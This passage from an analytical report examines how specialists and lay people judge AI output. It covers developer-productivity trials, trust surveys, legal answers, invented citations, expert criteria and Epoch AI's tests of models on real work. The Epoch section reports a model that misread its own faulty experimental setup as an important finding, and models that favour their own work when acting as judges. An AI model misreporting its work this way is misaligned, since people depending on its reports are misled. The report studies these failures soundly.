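| Single notice at the start | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) |
| Reminder with every answer | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) |
| Alert that interrupted the work | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) |

On two tasks that involved code, the professionals noticed less often than general users did (0.0% versus 8.1% on one task, and 9.1% versus 13.5% on the other). Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that professionals focus on the quality of the agent's output and assume that the agent is working properly.

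The difference may not be real. If each person did three tasks, as the study's design required, the table's percentages mean that the professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and general users in 84 of 552 (15.2%). Even if we treat every task as independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. The group sizes are also puzzling, because they add up to 183, 60 and 60, but elsewhere the paper reports assigning 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings.

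Every task involved deception, so someone who suspected everything would have scored perfectly. The study therefore gives an error detection rate but no false alarm rate. It also covered areas such as healthcare and hiring, where an IT professional may be a lay person. The results still count against the idea that technical expertise gives much protection, because the professionals did not do clearly better even on the code tasks.

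### Experienced developers misjudge their own gains

Experts can also be wrong about how much an AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

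These percentages refer to the time a task takes. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even at 2%, the developers were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

These developers knew their projects well, so they were in a good position to judge the code. But they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without help. A developer may remember how quickly the AI produced a draft and forget the time spent on prompts, waiting and corrections. The trial had no novices, so it can't show whether experts misjudge their gains more or less than other people do.

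The slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks:

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
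| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include the possibility of no change. METR believes the estimates probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI were often missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

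Other problems make the results harder to interpret. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining or from submitting tedious tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, working without AI would look faster than it is. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

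METR concludes from its conversations with participants that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. It also warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. The developers who stayed out of the experiment were relying on such estimates. They may have been right this time, since the tools had improved, but the experiment can't confirm that without data from them.

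### Trust and experience in the Stack Overflow surveys

The largest source on what programmers think of AI is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 2025, 46% of respondents said they did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% the year before, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The share who did trust it in 2025 was 29% according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) and 31% according to the company's 2026 results page.

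More experienced developers were more distrustful of AI. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted AI and 3% highly trusted it. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 6.1% of people learning to code highly trusted it and 31.3% somewhat trusted it. In total, about 37% of learners trusted AI output, compared with about 30% of all respondents.

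We would expect this if experience helps people notice errors, but there are other explanations. Like other specialists, veterans may give AI harder tasks or reject good work. Trust also varied between countries, from 56% in India to 22% in Germany, so part of the gap could come from where learners and veterans live. Learners were less enthusiastic about AI tools in general, though, with 53% holding a favourable view compared with 60% of all respondents. A learner may believe that an AI's code is usually right and still dislike relying on it.

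Learners can also come to trust an AI more while becoming more aware of its limits. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 advanced computer science students before and after they used GitHub Copilot on a large existing program. The students' trust rose on average, both after a first lesson and after a ten-day project. But after the project, they stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check its work and do some tasks by hand.

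In 2026, Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted AI output as part of their work and offered a new set of answers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these results for 14,304 respondents:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
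| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow calls the rise in trust from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026 a huge increase, counting all four answers that include some trust in the 2026 figure. Most of the increase may come from the change in the question. Someone who checks everything an AI writes might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026, without changing their mind. The share of respondents favourable to AI tools hardly changed, from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. The fall in learners' trust from 49% in 2024 to 37% in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because Stack Overflow added a neutral answer that year.

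The published 2026 trust figures combine all levels of experience, so they don't show whether veterans are still the most distrustful. Comparing groups across years would be difficult anyway, because the 2026 survey no longer asked respondents whether they were developers by profession, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*.

Experienced developers use AI less than early-career developers, though the difference is smaller than might be expected from the figures on distrust. In early 2026, 68% of early-career developers used AI at work every day, compared with 59% of mid-career developers and 56% of experienced ones, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). A veteran can distrust an AI and still find it useful if checking its work is quick. Developers also seem to consider ease of checking when they choose tasks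 for AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% used AI to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

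## Do lawyers and lay people judge AI legal work differently?

In separate studies, lay people and law professors both preferred AI's legal answers to human ones when they didn't know who had written them. The two groups judged different answers, so the results don't show which group is harsher. Legal advice can't be tested quickly, the way a program can be run, and a client may discover that it was bad only when a court rules against them. Citations to cases that an AI made up are easy to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists, yet lawyers still file them.

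### Lay people reading legal advice

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024, presented at the CHI conference in 2025) reports three experiments with 288 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on Reddit. GPT-4o answered every question, and so did a lawyer who specialised in that area of law. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine AI answers and nine lawyers' answers, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

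| Participants | AI's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the source (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Did not know the source, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Knew the source (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Both groups that didn't know the source significantly preferred the AI's advice, but by half a point or less. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, the effect sizes imply that about 71% of the first group and 64% of the second gave the AI higher ratings on average. The people who knew the source had no clear preference.

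In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how sure they were that an AI or a lawyer had written each answer. Their average score for telling the two apart was 0.59, somewhat better than guessing. Readers in the earlier experiments may therefore have had some sense of which answers came from AI, and preferred them anyway.

A reader who recognises an AI's style still may not know whether its advice is right, and nobody in the study assessed the accuracy of the answers. In one question, a council had told someone to replace a planned metal fence with a plain timber one. GPT-4o advised following the council's directions and consulting a professional. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The lawyer said these requirements concern the fence's height, not its material or colour.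 Someone who doesn't know planning law can see that the two answers differ but can't tell which one to follow.

The AI's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with the lawyers' 170, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. The AI's answers were also harder to read, scoring 72 on the Lix scale, which adds the average sentence length to the percentage of long words, while the lawyers' answers scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complex language for good advice, but they didn't test this by matching the answers for complexity. Readers may also have liked the AI's more decisive tone. Lawyers often hedge, and one told a tenant that an argument in the tenant's favour was hard to make.

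Readers' preference for the AI may also be specific to these three lawyers, who worked unpaid and wrote one-paragraph summaries, which lawyers rarely give clients. Testing more participants makes the average ratings more precise but can't show whether readers would prefer the AI to other lawyers.

### Law professors comparing answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) tested specialists in their own subject. Sixteen American professors who taught contract law from the same textbook wrote questions that first-year students might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. One was whether someone who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

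Each professor answered ten of their colleagues' questions. The researchers gave them about three minutes per answer and discouraged research. Two Google AI tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook. The researchers told both tools to keep their answers about as long as the professors' typical answers.

The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, a few of them between two AI answers, without knowing who had written the answers. Each time, they chose the answer they would rather give a student, and they could flag either answer as harmful to learning. They preferred AI answers to professors' answers 75.33% of the time. On average, they flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

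All sixteen professors preferred AI answers overall, each choosing them at least 56% of the time. The quality of the professors' own answers varied much more. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of comparisons with AI. Their harm rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so at least one professor wrote harmful answers less often than the AI tools did.

### Did style explain the preference?

Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer that a computer can count without understanding the law, such as length, reading ease and confident wording. They then fitted a model that predicts a professor's choice from the differences between two answers:

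log odds of choosing A over B = Σ βₖ × (feature k of A − feature k of B)

Each β measures a feature's effect when the others stay the same. Length had the largest effect (β = 0.634), so an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar rival would win about 65% of the time. Confident wording had no clear effect. Answers that were easier to read were slightly less likely to win, as were answers with features meant to help students learn, such as asking them questions.

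So the professors, like the lay readers of British legal advice, tended to prefer text that was harder to read. This weakens the idea that only people without training mistake complexity for quality. Complex wording may sometimes reflect better content, because exceptions and qualifications make sentences longer. In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, co-author Julian Nyarko says the AI answers were often more complete and covered exceptions that the professors left out.

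The researchers also sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the model's estimate of how likely the AI was to win on style alone. The AI won more often than predicted, especially in the group where its predicted chances were lowest. They conclude that content probably explains part of the preference. But the model didn't measure every aspect of style, so qualities such as polish or elegant phrasing could explain some of the gap. Length may also partly reflect useful content, so some of the apparent effect of style may come from substance.

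### Did stronger professors judge differently?

Salinas and colleagues tested whether stronger professors see flaws in AI answers that average professors miss. They measured a professor's strength by how often the professor's own answers beat the AI's. Stronger professors were not clearly more likely to choose human answers.

The researchers also checked whether stronger professors were better at recognising good human answers. For each judge, they estimated the other professors' strength from everyone else's votes, so that the judge's own choices couldn't affect the result. Judges generally chose human answers more often when a stronger professor had written them, but this tendency was not strongly related to the judge's own strength. With only sixteen judges, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Writing a good answer in three minutes is also a different skill from finding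 a subtle error in someone else's.

The professors agreed with one another more often than a calculated minimum, and Salinas and colleagues argue from this that they shared a professional standard. If 75% of judges prefer the AI answer in a pair, that minimum is |1 − 2 × 0.75|, or 50%. But judges who each chose the AI answer at random with 75% probability would agree in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²), so exceeding the minimum is weak evidence of a shared standard.

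A better baseline is the 62% to 65% agreement expected if the professors had chosen at random but picked Gemini as often as they actually did. They agreed about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases and legal doctrine, 68% on specific cases and statutes, and 77% on policy questions. Their agreement was well above the baseline only on policy questions, which is surprising because those have the least settled answers.

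### Limits of the comparison

The professors chose the answer they preferred, which was not necessarily the correct one. An answer with an error they missed could still win, and they would not have flagged that error as harmful. This is less worrying than it would be with lay judges, because the professors taught the subject. They had also labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, and the AI won about as often on those as on the rest.

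The time limit probably favoured the AI. A professor with an hour and a library might have added the exceptions that made the AI answers more complete. The task was also short tutoring, which is much easier than advising a client whose documents are incomplete and whose opponent will look for mistakes. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and professors from top-ranked law schools were over-represented.

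The AI tools date from August 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. To compare more models, the researchers used another AI, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. They had found that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI model above the professors.

### Blind judgement and known AI work

These professors were harsh mainly about one another's work, which suggests that knowing more does not by itself make experts judge AI more harshly. Expert raters in medicine have also preferred AI answers in some blind comparisons. Expertise may make people more sensitive to faults in any answer, which helps AI when its answers have fewer faults than the human ones.

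The professors' choices also conflicted with what many of them had believed about AI. Nyarko says that many participants hadn't expected it to perform nearly as well as they did, and that the researchers had expected it to rank only in the top third. In autumn 2024, he had given his students an AI tutor for contract law and had to correct its mistakes fairly often. His low expectations were reasonable given that experience, but the models had improved since then.

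These blind results don't show how lawyers would judge work they knew came from AI. In the British experiments, the preference for AI advice disappeared among people who knew the source, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher than people who didn't know it. They also rated the AI's advice slightly higher, so there is no sign that the label lowered their opinion of it. The evidence that labelling changed the preference is weak, though, because it comes from two groups of 50 people.

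The law professors judged the answers without labels showing which came from AI. If they had known, they might have marked the AI answers down, as some physicians appeared to do with medical answers when they knew the source. Practising lawyers usually know when they have used AI, and they often read a single draft with nothing to compare it with. They could be more suspicious than the professors, or accept a weak draft because they never see a better one.

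### Invented citations

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited numerous cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin, tracks such decisions. It includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, plus a few where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

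*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 885 American entries for self-represented people and 587 for lawyers in October 2026. These numbers can't show which group makes the mistake more often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. They also leave out everyone who checked the citations and removed the false ones.

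New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 for the fourth quarter so far, and says Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The fourth-quarter figure will probably rise, partly because the quarter had more than five weeks left. The database had also grown by 150 cases since 10 October, more than the 117 counted for the quarter, which suggests that some decisions reach it late.

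An invented case is also the easiest legal error to check for. Hicks lists what catches each kind of mistake, and some of these checks require much more legal knowledge than others:

| Error | What catches it | Legal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation | Very little |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully | Often considerable |
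| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case | Some |
| The argument gives up something the client could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Considerable |

Legal training does little to help someone spot an invented case just by reading the brief. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin points out that no lawyer knows every past case and that citations follow a standard format, which makes them easy for AI to imitate. An experienced lawyer may doubt an unfamiliar case that sounds famous, but has little reason to doubt one that sounds obscure. The only reliable check is to look the case up, which a lay person can also do.

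### Why lawyers don't always look

Some lawyers may assume that an AI tool has already checked its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found false or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that retrieve real sources. Those tools have probably improved since, but Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 American cases in the database that named products sold to lawyers.

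Others may not think of themselves as using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

Checking also takes time, and most checks find nothing. Suppose an AI invents one citation in 200. About 90% of briefs with 20 citations would then contain no invented cases (0.995²⁰). A lawyer who checked every citation in the first five briefs would probably find none and might reasonably start to doubt that checking was worthwhile. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, describes research at the University of Wollongong that uses the term "verification drift" for this kind of change, in which users start out cautious but gradually come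 to trust the AI's polished answers.

Knowing about AI's failures isn't always enough to make a lawyer correct them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and presumably knew more than most lawyers about these failures. After learning that quotations in his filing were false, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The cases were real, so he could have read them to correct the argument.

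Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer promised a court he wouldn't repeat his mistake, then cited non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. Such examples show that a person can have the knowledge, the means and a strong reason to check, and still not do it, though they are extreme and don't show how lawyers usually behave.

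### Being able to check and actually checking

For errors that a reader wouldn't notice without checking, the difference comes down to simple arithmetic:

share of errors caught = share checked × share of checks that reveal the error

In a hypothetical example, a lawyer can recognise 90% of misused cases by reading them, but reads only one in five of the cases an AI cites. The lawyer therefore catches 18% of the misused cases. A person representing themselves who can recognise only 20% of misused cases, but reads every case cited, catches 20%. The lawyer is much better at recognising misused cases but catches slightly fewer of them because they read fewer of the citations.

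Researchers at Boston University tested whether warnings make people check ChatGPT's work more, Scientific American reports. They warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks to do with it. Students warned about sources were significantly more likely to verify its work on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

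Some participants said they already trusted AI to do mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. The participants were students, so the experiment can't show how much a warning would change lawyers' behaviour. But it suggests that general warnings about AI may fail partly because people can accept that a tool makes mistakes and still trust it for the task they are doing.

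Rewards and feedback may help more. Scientific American also describes a Wharton School experiment in which participants received feedback after each item and cash for correct answers. Both made people less likely to follow faulty AI, though neither stopped it completely. Lawyers have financial reasons to check too, but a court may respond only months after the filing, and only if someone notices the error, while lawyers see right away how much time they save by not checking.

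People who check AI output may still be unable to judge whether it is accurate. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students reported verifying AI output, but fewer felt they had become better at judging its accuracy. One student accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar area of tax law and later concluded that judging the AI's answers depended on understanding the field.

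## What do specialists look for that other readers miss?

Two people can rate the same answer differently even when neither has missed a mistake, because they want different things from it. A dietitian may mark down an accurate meal plan because it ignores what the client has already tried, while the client likes it because it is short and gives examples. The simple model of perceived accuracy leaves out these differences because it sorts answers only into right and wrong.

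Suppose a reader scores an answer from 0 to 10 on several qualities, then averages the scores according to how much each quality matters to them:

rating = Σ (weight of quality k × score on quality k)

A specialist and a lay reader can agree on how clear and detailed two answers are but disagree about which is better, because they weight those qualities differently. For example, one answer might score 9 for clarity and 5 for specific detail, and another 6 and 8. A lay reader who gives clarity 70% of the weight would rate the first answer 7.8 and the second 6.6. A specialist who gives detail 80% of the weight would rate them 5.8 and 7.6. If a lay reader never thinks of a quality, it has zero weight in their rating.

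### Criteria for nutrition advice and maths help

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had previously had help from a dietitian or tutor. Participants read three requests to a chatbot in their area and wrote criteria for a good answer to each. They then read three AI answers to each request and could revise or add criteria. Five AI models did the same exercise. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the quality of their answers and criteria is out of date, but people's criteria have probably changed less.

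These are some of the criteria:

| Request | Specialist | Lay person | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a breakfast cereal | Less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and protein | Every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | A detailed assessment of the added sugar |
| Losing weight | No specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advice against harmful or unsustainable diets |
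| Getting a hint for an algebra problem | Alternative approaches to the problem | A walk through the steps from the beginning, showing where the student is | Guidance that doesn't solve the whole problem |

A list of everything in a sugary cereal would satisfy a lay person, who would then have to decide whether the amount of sugar was acceptable. The dietitian's criterion settles that question. The model's criterion for weight loss sounds sensible, but it is useful only to someone who knows which diets are harmful. When one AI answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which alternates days of eating more and less carbohydrate, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both, which the models' criteria did not do.

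Some subjects came up only among specialists. Before they read any answers, dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about the safety of a diet and 2.6 about asking the person follow-up questions. Lay people wrote none about either. Teachers wrote an average of 1.4 about correct mathematical language, and lay people wrote none. But teachers and lay people both wrote an average of 5.6 criteria about explaining the reasoning behind each step.

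Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay people care more than specialists about clarity and layout. This was true before participants saw any answers, when lay people wrote criteria about visual formatting and specialists wrote none. But after reading the answers, dietitians wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about making them understandable, and lay people wrote 1.8. Dietitians may take clarity for granted until they see an answer that lacks it. With only five people in each group, one participant who wrote many criteria could also have shifted these averages considerably.

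### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers. They wrote 12 questions about those papers and judged an AI's answers aloud as they read them. They then went through the answers again with a list of 34 questions about possible errors.

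Without the list, all ten noticed places where the AI had misunderstood a paper. Eight noticed that it had missed a main point, and eight complained that it was wordy. They also rejected answers that contained nothing false. For example, when one scientist asked how diffractive optics (components that bend light using fine patterns) are made, the AI described their properties and uses instead.

Specialists look for missing details that could make a correct answer useless. In an earlier stage of the research, the AI was asked how engineers had tested some microphones. It correctly named the four measurements they had made, but left out the sound level, the equipment and the test conditions. A lay reader would probably think the answer was complete, but a specialist would know that the results mean little without those details, because the microphones' measured sensitivity depends on them.

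Before using the list, only one of the ten scientists set out to check the AI's citations, and one noticed a wrong citation by chance because the AI had made a mistake in the scientist's own name. With the list, eight found invented citation details, according to the paper's table, though its text names only five of them. Rereading the answers alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the scientists found few new errors of most other kinds on the second pass.

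Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists may not have known that AI models invent citations, and that they had limited time. Like lawyers who missed invented cases, the specialists missed an error that a lay person could have found by looking up the citations. The scientists concentrated on what their training had taught them to care about, such as numbers, equations and whether the answer showed an understanding of the physics. Someone with AI literacy but no knowledge of the field might have started with the references.

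In the first stage of the research, two scientists and a specialist in language software described the problems in 68 answers. They used 49 labels, of which 20 were used by both the scientists and the software specialist, 15 only by the scientists, and 14 only by the software specialist. For one answer about tests of a microphone array, the software specialist noted that important information was missing. One of the scientists also saw that the answer got the history of the tests wrong.

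The AI was a small open model, much weaker than current ones, so the number of errors is weak evidence about today's systems. The study also had no lay group and didn't measure how often the scientists objected to something that was correct.

### What AI judges reward

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers because specialists are slow and expensive. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues compared such AI judges with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). When choosing the better of two answers to the same request, the dietitians agreed with the AI judges 68% of the time, and the psychologists 64%. Random choices would agree about half the time. Models have improved since 2024, but newer models' judgments can still differ from those of specialists.

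*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* describes an experiment with 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. An AI analysed them in two ways. In the simpler version, it wrote its analysis in one step. In the structured version, it followed a series of prompts to identify hidden assumptions, look for omissions, find patterns and argue against its own conclusions.

Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, scored the structured version 15.6% to 32.0% higher. Judges from two other model families also scored it higher, by somewhat smaller margins. When AI judges chose between the two versions without scoring criteria, they picked the structured one 96.2% of the time.

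Four specialists read the simpler and structured versions of the analyses without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simpler version because it was more concrete and kept to the facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges had praised the structured version most for bringing out assumptions, but the two specialists who preferred the simpler version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

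Four people are far too few to show what most specialists prefer, but their choices do show that specialists don't share the AI judges' near-unanimous preference. If each specialist had a 96.2% chance of preferring the structured version, the chance that at most one of the four would prefer it is about one in 5,000.

The paper's explanation is that specialists already know most of what their field leaves unsaid, so an analysis that spells it out tells them nothing new. A newcomer might find the same analysis very helpful. If so, the AI judges may have judged more like lay readers than specialists, but the experiment included no lay readers for comparison. AI judges don't always disagree with experts. In the law professors' blind comparisons, an AI judge agreed with the majority as often as the most typical professor did.

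### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had tested six models on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The 11 tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task. Epoch checked the results against the requirements it sets for its own staff.

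The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

Some of the faults were errors that a specialist would be more likely to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A researcher would suspect the setup before accepting that finding, as a lay reader might. Other faults were matters of judgement. Fable 5.1 had seen many examples of Epoch's style, but its graph was so crowded that it was hard to take in, whereas an Epoch designer drew a clean, simple one.

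Requiring everything to be right makes a large difference to how capable an AI seems. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. These are hypothetical figures:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average share met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 82% | 2% |
| 97% | 97% | 54% |

Someone who is happy with a mostly good draft would see steady improvement, while a specialist who needs finished work would see almost nothing but failure for a long time, followed by rapid success. The specialist's low opinion of the AI could be fair and still become outdated quickly.

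In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set a record on that index. Someone who had seen only the index would think the two models were about equally capable, but the staff who graded their work would not.

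Hong and colleagues say benchmarks can differ from real work because they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the tests. In the November round, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings. An automatic test may not penalise any of this. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so using them as judges might have hidden these weaknesses.

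Some of the 17-point gap could be luck. October's average covered 11 tasks, so going from complete failure to complete success on one would raise a model's average by about nine points. The standard also depends on the role. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but didn't meet the standard for Epoch's own employees.

### Poetry and fiction

A poem has no right answer to check, so readers differ mainly because they value different things. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested lay readers on poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Walt Whitman and Sylvia Plath, and on poems GPT-3.5 wrote in the same styles. In the first experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether each poem was by a person or an AI. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50%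 expected by chance.

In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems, and the AI's scored higher overall. People rated a poem lower when told that an AI had written it. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI's poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. Most participants rarely read poetry. A literature professor might value the difficulty that put them off, but the study had no group of specialists to test this. Lay readers don't always prefer simpler text. In the British legal study, they preferred the AI's advice, which was harder to read.

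For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited both trained and lay readers, 159 in all. Writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes and three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

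When the AI systems had only instructions and examples to work from, trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, both for quality and for how well they matched the author's style. Lay readers had no consistent preference. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors. After that, trained readers preferred the AI's passages, and lay readers also shifted toward them.

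The researchers reported odds ratios, which are below 1 when readers favour the human passages and above 1 when they favour the AI's:

| Trained readers' judgement | AI with instructions and examples | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Fine-tuning gave the AI a very large advantage in style but a much smaller one in quality, so trained readers seem to have judged the two separately. Statistical analysis suggested that their preference changed because fine-tuning removed traits typical of AI writing, such as frequent clichés. The best AI-text detector flagged 97% of the AI passages generated before fine-tuning but only 3% of those generated after.

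The trained readers had therefore noticed something real in the first set of passages that many lay readers either missed or didn't mind. They also didn't object to AI writing in itself, at least when they didn't know its source. But the passages were short and the human writers were imitating someone else's style, so the experiment can't show whether readers would prefer an AI's novel or whether an AI could develop its own style.

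### Do these standards track quality or habit?

A specialist's standard may help people get better answers, or it may just be a habit of the profession. Many standards are probably a mix of the two. One dietitian wanted an answer to call added sugar "high", not "likely high", when it exceeded 20% of the daily value. Being clear about sugar is useful, but the exact cut-off is a convention.

Another dietitian required advice on Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, to include the rule that a person should drink one ounce of fluid a day for every two pounds of body weight. For someone who weighs 150 pounds, that is 75 ounces, or about 2.2 litres. An AI that recommended "about two litres a day" would fail this criterion even though its advice was almost the same. If the dietitian then counted the answer as wrong, that would be a false alarm in the simple model.

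Researchers could test some of these standards by measuring results. One teacher in Szymanski and colleagues' study wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while an AI model's standard called for the next steps too. An experiment could give students one kind of hint or the other, then see how many solved a similar problem alone. None of the studies of criteria, scientific papers or Epoch's work measured results this way, so they show what specialists want but not how much meeting those standards would help people.

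Agreement among specialists is weaker evidence, because people with the same training can share the same habits. The NASA scientists didn't always agree, though. Some wanted full technical detail, while others called the same amount wordy. Some admired the AI for admitting that it didn't know something, and others found this frustrating. Their different needs may explain part of the disagreement. One wanted to know how well the AI could present an analysis to a senior decision maker, who would presumably want less detail than a scientist would.

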